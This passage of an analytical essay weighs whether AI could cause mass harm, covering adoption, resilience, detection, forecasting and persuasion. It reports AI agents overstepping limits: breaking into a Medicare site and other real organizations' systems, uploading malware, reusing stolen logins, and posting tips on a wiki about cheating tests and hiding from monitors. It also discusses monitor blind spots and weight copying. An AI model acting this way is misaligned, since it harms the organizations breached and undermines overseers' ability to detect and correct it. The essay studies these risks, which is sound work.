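Slow adoption can also leave organizations exposed to attack for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the least protected, and these tend to be slow to adopt new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, but the delays that hold back AI's economic effects also hold back this defense, and attackers don't face the same delays.

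### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems arrived and spread within a decade, nothing about the result would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely because they expect AI to need long experience in the real world to become that capable.

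In the statement, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed letting current AI control critical systems on its own and wanted more openness from developers. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders could use it.

Some of their shared predictions now look too cautious. They expected AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but an OpenAI model has already solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Asterisk statement described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that couldn't work on its own for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company. Few people would say strong AGI had arrived by then, so AI can apparently be normal in its economic effects but already abnormal in other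 ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organization, STABL, and describe its outlook with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles outside the technology. They say many AI executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

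Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, but they expect society as a whole to keep changing only as fast as people and organizations do. They don't expect weak AI or restricted access to keep people safe, so they want a broad range of defenses. They say resilience is the most neglected of these and "must become central". Citing them for the view that AI is too limited to be dangerous is out of date.

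### What resilience would have to achieve

Many resilience measures don't depend on who the attacker is. A supplier who checks orders for dangerous materials can refuse one without knowing whether it came from a terrorist, a misaligned AI or someone the AI has deceived. Kapoor and Narayanan call for such checks, along with closer tracking of dangerous materials and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps. For computer systems, they recommend AI-assisted security testing for organizations that can't afford it and rewards for people who report flaws.

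To prevent a physical catastrophe, these measures would have to reach the weakest organizations as well as the best ones. How much a gap matters depends on the type of harm. If 95% of hospitals secure their computers, the other 5% are in danger but most patients are safe. A scarce material is different, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. If each of ten suppliers independently has a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 40%:

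1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The defenses also have to keep working if the defenders' own AI can't be trusted. The AI Futures Project argues that the offense-defense balance means little against misaligned AI, because the AI systems on both sides might be misaligned and make a deal with each other. Such a deal would defeat a defense that consists of one AI watching another. The argument is weaker against simpler safeguards, such as giving each program only the access it needs. After the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading is thought to have contributed to, new rules introduced circuit breakers that curb trading in an emergency. Safeguards like these don't depend on knowing the AI's goals, although a capable enough AI might find a way around them.

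Some measures that would help against human attackers could also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favor openly available models because such models spread the means of defense and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. They expect less disagreement over early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which would be useful whoever turns out to be right.

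A bigger problem is that much of this resilience doesn't exist yet. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan called the US government's efforts underwhelming and said it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they blame a political system with too many points at which someone can block a decision. There is some precedent for doing better, since the accidental Morris worm led government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. RAND also describes managing AI risk as one of five races between countries, which would give governments a selfish reason to invest. But skeptics who rely on resilience are predicting that governments will build it after mostly putting it off.

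### Whether adoption is a crux

Neither side's view seems to depend on how fast the whole economy adopts AI. If adoption were fast, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their prediction about jobs, but not their case on misuse, which never depended on slow adoption. If adoption were slow for decades, the AI Futures Project would still worry about AI companies, governments and armies. Evidence about those three would matter more to it, particularly evidence that AI wasn't speeding up AI research. Adoption matters most to people whose main fear is extinction by an AI that no longer needs human workers, because that can't happen until machines have taken over a great deal of physical work.

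The offense-defense balance is a better candidate for a crux. If AI gave attackers a lasting advantage that no realistic preparation could offset, Kapoor and Narayanan would lose their main reason for optimism about misuse. Good defenses would do less to reassure worried people, because the AI Futures Project agrees that external controls can work against AI of roughly human ability but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have also named a crux of their own. They agree that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful.

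An AI can get around slow adoption by acting before its release or by stealing access to computers, but it can't easily overcome a shortage of robots and automated factories unless people do the work instead. Competition will push companies to automate wherever it is profitable, while hospitals and regulators will probably stay slow to adopt AI however capable it becomes. That would keep AI out of some important decisions for years, but it would also delay better defenses in many of the places that most need them.

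## Whether people would notice and stop it in time

Slow adoption and physical obstacles give people time, but that time helps only if somebody uses it to find out what is happening and stop it. Many skeptics expect that somebody would, because a plan large enough to kill many people would need money, purchases, computing power and probably helpers, all of which leave traces. Banks record payments, suppliers know who ordered what, cloud companies bill for computing, and recruits talk.

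This argument targets the fifth premise, that nobody stops the AI in time. "Someone would notice" covers four separate steps:

1. The plan produces a signal, something that distinguishes it from ordinary activity.
2. Someone sees the signal.
3. Someone works out what is causing it.
4. Someone with the authority to act does so effectively.

Each step takes time. If the four delays are t₁ to t₄, and T is the time from the start of the plan until the harm is irreversible, people stop the plan only if:

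t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T

How long people have to notice and stop the harm depends on its kind. Nobody can take back stolen data once a thief has copied it, while an outbreak becomes uncontrollable when there are too many cases to trace. A building project does no harm until someone finishes it.

Skeptics are right that a large plan gives people many chances. If ten traces each had a 20% chance of leading someone through all four steps in time, the chance that at least one did would be about 89%:

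1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

As with an AI's repeated attempts, this depends on the chances being independent. An AI that can make one purchase look innocent can probably do the same with the other nine, and ten warnings may all go to the same busy agency.

### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, with dates for nearly every step, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent turned to the Medicare site after failing to get unpublished data from another Australian agency.

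| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff saw the email in a daily check | 84 |
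| September 15 | Staff confirmed the weakness | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had heard | 92 |
| September 24 | The government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI's own records of the agent's actions contained evidence of the breach from the first day, but the company took up to 54 days to find it. Services Australia didn't find the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it.

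OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since learned to warn people even when it has only partial information.

A law could shorten this second delay more easily than the first. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, while the United States has no law that would have required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. If Australia had had the European rule and the deadline had been counted from August 12, the email would have arrived 14 or 27 days sooner, depending on the incident's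 severity. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because the incident had not yet been found.

Skeptics can fairly argue that there was little to notice. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the agent had stopped Medicare from paying doctors, people would have complained the same morning, so the 88 days it took to confirm the weakness probably overstate how long people would need to notice something deadly. But if people notice an attack only when it starts causing damage, they can stop it only if the damage builds up slowly.

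### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations during the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left it with access.

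Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by July 24, began contacting the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30. But the earliest incident had happened in April, about three months before the review. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

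In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It published its account of all four incidents in September. The runs involved had each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so they were over long before anyone at the company knew about them.

The quickest response came from an automatic security system, which removed malicious software about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it to a public library of code. The system could do this without identifying who or what had made the software, so it could skip the third step. However, blocking one action doesn't necessarily stop the agent responsible, as 15 computers had already run the software, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

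Anthropic took longer to work out the cause than the first report suggested. In July, it thought the incidents were mainly failures in how people had set up the tests, because Claude kept writing that everything around it was simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the model had been reckless. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The diagnosis matters because disconnecting a test from the internet is easy, but a reckless model may need retraining.

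### What the known cases leave out

The record is reassuring in that people found and contained every known case and nobody died, but it can't show how many incidents went unnoticed, because it includes only the ones somebody found. If people discovered only one incident in ten, the record would still show a perfect detection rate.

If a second search finds mostly the same incidents as the first, there are probably few left to find. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 records to about 481 million. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that few such incidents remain undetected in those records, although both searches relied on AI and could share blind spots.

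An incident on a German website suggests the opposite about OpenAI's agents. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used wiki for programmers, to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents used names suggesting a link to OpenAI. The site's moderator began deleting the pages, which anyone could read, in June, and the agents responded by making backups. Outside researchers discovered the activity in late August. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had by then known about it for weeks. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so someone at the company had probably already acted.

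In this case, a second search kept finding more sites. Within hours of the researchers' report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, had given their data to his own AI agent and was sharing other sites he found that way. A group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, and many still lacked independent confirmation or a link to any company. But OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the cases that made the news were only a small part of the total.

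The known cases also involve agents that were bad at hiding or didn't try. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. The agents on the German wiki discussed how to avoid detection, but on a public page. An AI that expected people to stop it and planned for that would presumably leave fewer signs. But most of these delays happened when developers had barely started looking.

Deliberate tests avoid the selection problem because they reveal gaps in monitoring without waiting for an agent to exploit them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers found such gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents this summer, and that the company was already widening the monitoring's coverage.

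### Digital and physical traces

A company that keeps good digital records can search them months later, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases. But the records usually belong to the developer, and outsiders learn what is in them only if the developer discloses it. An agent with enough access might also alter the records or turn off logging.

Physical work is visible to more people. Suppliers, delivery drivers, landlords and employees each see part of it, and physical evidence can't simply be deleted. But most equipment has ordinary uses, so what they see is often ambiguous. Physical work also makes T longer. If a project lasted a year and looked suspicious from the start, people could take the 88 days of the Medicare case, or even the seven months it took to find Anthropic's oldest incident, and still have time to act. If the first ten months looked like ordinary business,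 people would have only about 60 days to notice and act. The skeptic's argument therefore holds only if the traces appear early and are recognizable.

History offers examples of both success and failure:

| Case | First warning | When people established the truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Madoff's investment fraud | 1992, in a complaint to US regulators | December 2008, when Madoff confessed | Investors lost billions of dollars |
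| Soviet biological weapons program | 1979, after deaths near a military site | 1989, from a defector; Russia admitted it in 1992 | The program broke a treaty for well over a decade |
| North Korea's nuclear weapons | 1992, when inspectors found discrepancies | Over the following decade | First nuclear test in 2006 |
| Syria's secret reactor | By early 2007 | 2007 | Israel destroyed it that September, about six years after construction began |
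| Covid-19 | Late December 2019 | Early January 2020 | More than seven million reported deaths |

Covid-19 is the most worrying of these for anyone who relies on detection. Doctors noticed unusual cases within weeks of the first known illnesses, and scientists identified the virus soon afterwards, but governments failed to contain it. Other countries had years of warning about North Korea's nuclear program and judged the consequences of stopping it by force to be too severe. The Syrian reactor is a better example for skeptics. Israel found it late but still had time to destroy it before it operated, because construction was slow.

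The evidence on whether helpers talk is also mixed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners finds that a typical workplace fraud lasts about a year before anyone detects it, and that tips, often from employees, expose more frauds than audits do. This supports skeptics who expect helpers to talk. But the Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and kept its scale secret from the West until one of them defected. The Soviet state could control its borders and imprison people who talked. An AI that recruited strangers over the internet could do neither, but it could tell each of them much less than the Soviet program told its workers.

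### More agents and better searches

As more people use agents, suspicious behavior will be harder to pick out. If harmless activity grew tenfold and the rules for raising an alarm stayed the same, false alarms would also grow tenfold, and each alarm would be about a tenth as likely to be real. Activity surrounding a break-in can also look ordinary. In the Australian case, the deputy prime minister said visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal".

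In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million records, and these contained only four serious incidents. Reading all 9.2 million at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 770 working years, so Claude did it instead. OpenAI is also using AI to examine about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Neither company could search its records this thoroughly without AI, and few of the organizations that agents break into could afford a similar search.

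A defender's AI can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case. This monitor read the model's written reasoning after the event and concluded from it that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. Nolan reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

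Monitors that block an action as it happens did better, and Anthropic says they reliably catch this kind of behavior. They also let people see a signal within seconds instead of weeks, which is probably the largest improvement available. But they protect people only from agents whose operators have installed them, and Anthropic had switched off its usual hacking safeguards for the tests in which Claude broke into real systems.

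### From noticing to stopping

Stopping an agent is easy while its developer controls the computers it runs on. Anthropic ended its hacking tests within a day, and OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring. Stopping an AI is much harder if it is running on someone else's computers. If an AI copied its weights, the files that make up a trained model, to computers elsewhere, its developer could no longer simply switch it off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights.

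Governments would then have to decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Drastic responses, such as shutting down networks or data centers, would hurt people who depend on those systems, so officials would want to be fairly sure of the cause before ordering one. The more harm a response would do, the longer they are likely to take to decide. They might also hesitate if earlier alarms had turned out to be false.

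Late discovery also gives an AI more chances to try again. Nobody could use the Medicare breach as a reason to restrain other agents until OpenAI found it in August.

### Whose conclusions depend on detection

Skeptics such as Hiltzik, who expect people to keep control, would lose their main reason for calm if dangerous plans could regularly go unnoticed until it was too late. Pinker and Marcus would still have other reasons. Proof that people could catch and stop any misbehaving agent within hours would be very reassuring about today's systems. It would reassure people such as Hubinger less, because they mainly worry about a superintelligence, which might recognize the monitors and avoid them.

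An AI could get around detection by making each step look ordinary or by acting too fast for people to respond. Looking ordinary is difficult if the plan needs a scarce material whose sellers check their customers, as supporters of resilience want them to, and acting fast is difficult if the plan needs months of physical work. Detection therefore works best against plans that physical obstacles already slow down, and worst against plans an AI could carry out entirely on computers, though those plans would have to cause mass death without further physical work.

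As AI improves, monitors and concealment should both get better, and nobody knows which will improve faster. The delays caused by people and institutions won't shrink automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days. But a report only helps once somebody reads it, and OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread for almost 36 hours, longer than any of Claude's break-ins took.

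## Whether greater intelligence would overcome the obstacles

People who disagree about whether an AI could get past monitors, suppliers and suspicious helpers often have different AIs in mind. Skeptics tend to describe existing agents, which lose track of long projects and discuss on public web pages how to avoid detection. Coxon and Hubinger worry mainly about future systems far more capable than any person. Both sides can be right about the AI they have in mind. The 2025 trial in which AI barely helped beginners in a laboratory is good evidence about 2025 models, but weak evidence about a system that could run the laboratory better than its scientists.

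Much of the dispute between Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters is about later systems, as their joint statement shows. According to Asterisk, the statement grew out of a workshop where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They all agreed that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris. But the three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

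### Intelligence and power

In a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

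Some skeptics describe the danger as two steps. Greater capability may give an AI more power, and enough power may lead to a loss of human control. These skeptics accept that capability will probably keep increasing, so they want to prevent the first step by restricting what AI systems can access. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could restrict a sufficiently capable AI, so they focus on making sure a powerful AI has acceptable aims.

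Capability can itself be a way to get power, however. Nobody gave the July agents access to Hugging Face. They got in because they were good at hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends partly on how many other abilities work like this, and they predict that there are few tasks in the real world where AI will outclass people as it does in chess. They name two where they think skilled people are already close to the limit, because the remaining errors come from chance:

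- **Forecasting:** AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams with simple software.
- **Persuasion:** AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

If an AI with a harmful plan could predict how banks, suppliers and police would react, it could plan around them, and if it could persuade people to do almost anything, it would have far less trouble getting physical work done.

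### Forecasting

In February 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. AI has improved quickly since then. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

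The most direct comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts after the events have happened. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. If the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

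The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has consistently found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, which ForecastBench doesn't test.

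Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows forecasters the current price. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, AI or human, had clearly improved on the prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This gives some support to the idea that part of the error in forecasts is irreducible.

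In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company and used to doubt that AI could compete explains AI's recent progress. AI can do in half an hour the research that would take this forecaster a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can check past cases and figures where people rely on judgment. The forecaster regards AI's tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than to wins in strict contests, but no longer thinks anyone can dismiss them.

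A planner has to predict what would happen if it took a particular step, which is harder than predicting whether something will happen, as most tournament questions require. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

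Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AI matched very good individual forecasters within about 18 months of the prediction, though nobody has shown that it is meaningfully better than a good team.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to skeptics. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz went along with an AI persuader 67.5% of the time and with a paid human persuader 59.9%. The human persuaders were not experts, but later experiments included some who were.

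Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers gave the human experts every chance. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions more than any group of people did:

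| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after being coached with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

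The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

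Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, but speed seems to have helped AI in both of the areas they chose. They could reply that people can gain the same speed by using AI themselves. A forecaster can have an AI do the research, and a debater could send messages drafted by an AI, which the experiment didn't allow.

None of this shows that AI can persuade people to harm themselves or others. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did, but people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in 2025 to an earlier test involving a £20 bonus. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had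 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on giving.

An AI that needs helpers for months would have to keep persuading them, and its success would depend partly on what they can check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the AI's advice 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who didn't. The questions were hard enough that people typically got about half of them wrong on their own, so they had little reason to trust their first answer. Still, the result suggests that helpers would more easily notice bad advice about a machine that won't start than a lie about what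 the machine is for.

An AI could also talk to thousands of strangers and work only with those who agree. If one in 1,000 would help with something plainly dangerous and one in 100 would report the approach, 10,000 conversations would yield about ten helpers and 100 reports. These numbers are invented, and an AI that chose its targets well could get better results, but they show why being somewhat more persuasive than a debater isn't enough to recruit people without being reported.

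### Work that software can check

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers software can check. On such tasks, a developer can automatically reward a model for each success, and a team of agents can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Open-ended work has no such check, so someone has to decide what is worth trying, what would count as evidence, and when to give up and start again.

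The strongest case for rapid gains comes from mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down and produce infinite speeds. The computer-checked proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for generations, so AI can clearly do more than repeat what people already know.

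The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people did part of the open-ended work by choosing a promising approach. The agents would still have done an enormous amount of difficult work, but they could use a computer to check whether each proof was valid.

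### Research papers that the experts rejected

The best test of open-ended work comes from a project called CRUX. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives its full name as Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it started with. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of AI use, extra computing power and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on a scale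 from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and both reviewers found their initial ideas reasonable. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data and gave up on them too soon. The first agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The second rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued in its paper that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

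The agents also made poor use of good criticism. An AI reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human experts and never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

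Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the scores weren't close, and the failures resemble those that Reilly and colleagues found when they tested agents on real laboratory decisions and the agents chose poor next steps.

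Kapoor and Narayanan expect this difference to persist, and in November Kapoor and colleagues described a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. But OpenAI's agents are succeeding more often at the company's everyday research, which suggests that AI is getting better at messier work too.

### Which kind of task a harmful plan resembles

Hacking is mostly checkable, because an agent either gets into a system or doesn't. Moving money and writing software are similar. An AI could therefore be very good at the early, digital steps of a harmful plan. The later steps look more like open-ended research. No program can determine whether a helper will stay silent for six months, whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or the equipment is dirty, or how a government will respond to something that has never happened.

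Faster thinking speeds up only part of such a plan. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply a rule from computing called Amdahl's law to AI research, and it works equally well here. If f is the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes it, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project takes a year and AI does the mental work 100 times faster. If mental work takes up half of that year, the project still takes about six months. If it takes up 90%, the project takes about 40 days, which would leave people much less time to notice it. Both estimates assume that the AI follows the same plan, but a more intelligent AI might find one that needs less physical work.

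An AI might also turn open-ended work into work that can be checked, as developers have done with forecasting. Predicting events takes judgment, but every question eventually has an answer. The Hindustan Times explains that developers give an AI only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and run it again. A person can't forget the outcome and try again. Some of AI's recent progress therefore comes from finding a way to score a task that seemed to need life experience.

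An AI can learn forecasting from thousands of past events, but few people have ever tried to kill others on a vast scale. It also couldn't practice in the real world without revealing what it was doing. It would need simulations or cheap experiments, both of which have limits.

A simulation helps only if it is accurate in the ways that matter. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself because the rules describe the game completely, but self-driving cars had to learn on real roads. An AI that tries millions of plans in a flawed simulation may just find the ones that exploit the simulation's errors, much as agents learn to cheat a faulty scorer. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to examine what prevents companies from testing drugs by computer. Better simulations would bring large medical benefits, but they would also remove some of the protection that slow experiments provide.

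Cheap experiments are more promising when the result is simple to measure. In GPT-5's protein experiments, for example, people had set a clear target, the cost of the protein. Experiments on how people and institutions behave are harder to run quietly. The AI Futures Project replies that an AI might not need them, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day and an efficient learner could learn a lot from them.

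A second possibility is to train an AI to do the checking. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards, and agents might then improve quickly. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Whether superintelligence is possible

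Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent because intelligence has many dimensions and nobody can rank different species on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, so people can debate whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Likewise, Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though people can argue about whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

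The group also sees no reason why the best human performance should be the limit. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get. Researchers then identified superforecasters, and later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Evolution didn't select people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be a coincidence if humans had reached the maximum.

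These arguments are convincing evidence that an AI could surpass people and that the word "superintelligence" is meaningful, but they don't show how much power the extra intelligence would bring. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that there may not be much room to improve at forecasting. An AI could exceed every human at every mental task and still need time and scarce materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, that people will have AI to help them too, is also incomplete. They assume that this AI will be on people's side and that people will be able to contribute something. They acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If the same became true of security or military planning, people would be safe only if their AI's aims were good. The AI Futures Project compares this to an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer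 security but still checks whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

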